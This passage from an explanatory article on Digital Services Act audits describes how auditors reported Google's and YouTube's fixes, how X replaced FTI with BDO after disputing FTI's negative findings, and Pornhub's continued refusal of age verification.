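Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of its 21 negative findings. It fixed 11 of these during the audit, and EY assessed those fixes. For the other seven, the only evidence readers had was Google's own statement. EY also found that YouTube handled three of ten notices from "trusted flaggers" too slowly. These are expert organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority. YouTube said it had improved the process in March 2025, before the audit period ended, but EY didn't test the new process. On some other findings, Google promised changes only "to the extent necessary and appropriate", which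 leaves it free to decide later that none are needed.

### When the auditee disagrees

If the auditee disputes a fact, the auditor can correct it before publication. If the dispute is over a judgement, the report should include the auditee's response next to the finding so that readers can compare the arguments. The auditee may also openly accept the risk, in which case a named executive should sign for it.

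X disagreed with its first auditor, FTI Consulting, and hired BDO for the second audit. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently.

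BDO belongs to an industry group that says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. BDO reached no conclusion on ten such obligations at X, including those on which FTI had failed X. Of the 75 obligations BDO listed, 51 received a positive conclusion, with or without comments. Another 14 had not been triggered, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes for them.

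BDO, which audited X, called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", although it reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty with investigations and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the headline results would think X had done worse than Meta's platforms, but the auditors had only described missing evidence differently.

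FTI showed that auditors can test what is available and report the result. The argument for withholding a conclusion is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen, but auditors never see everything. Albert also points out that investigations and appeals can last for years, during which the audits would leave out the duties that most need examination. Some EU rules require changes of auditor to protect independence, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. The timing of X's change is harder to defend, because it came after X had rejected the first auditor's findings.

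Pornhub has a similar dispute with the same auditor, FTI. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the site again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, saying that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI can't make Pornhub act on the finding. That power belongs to the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes.
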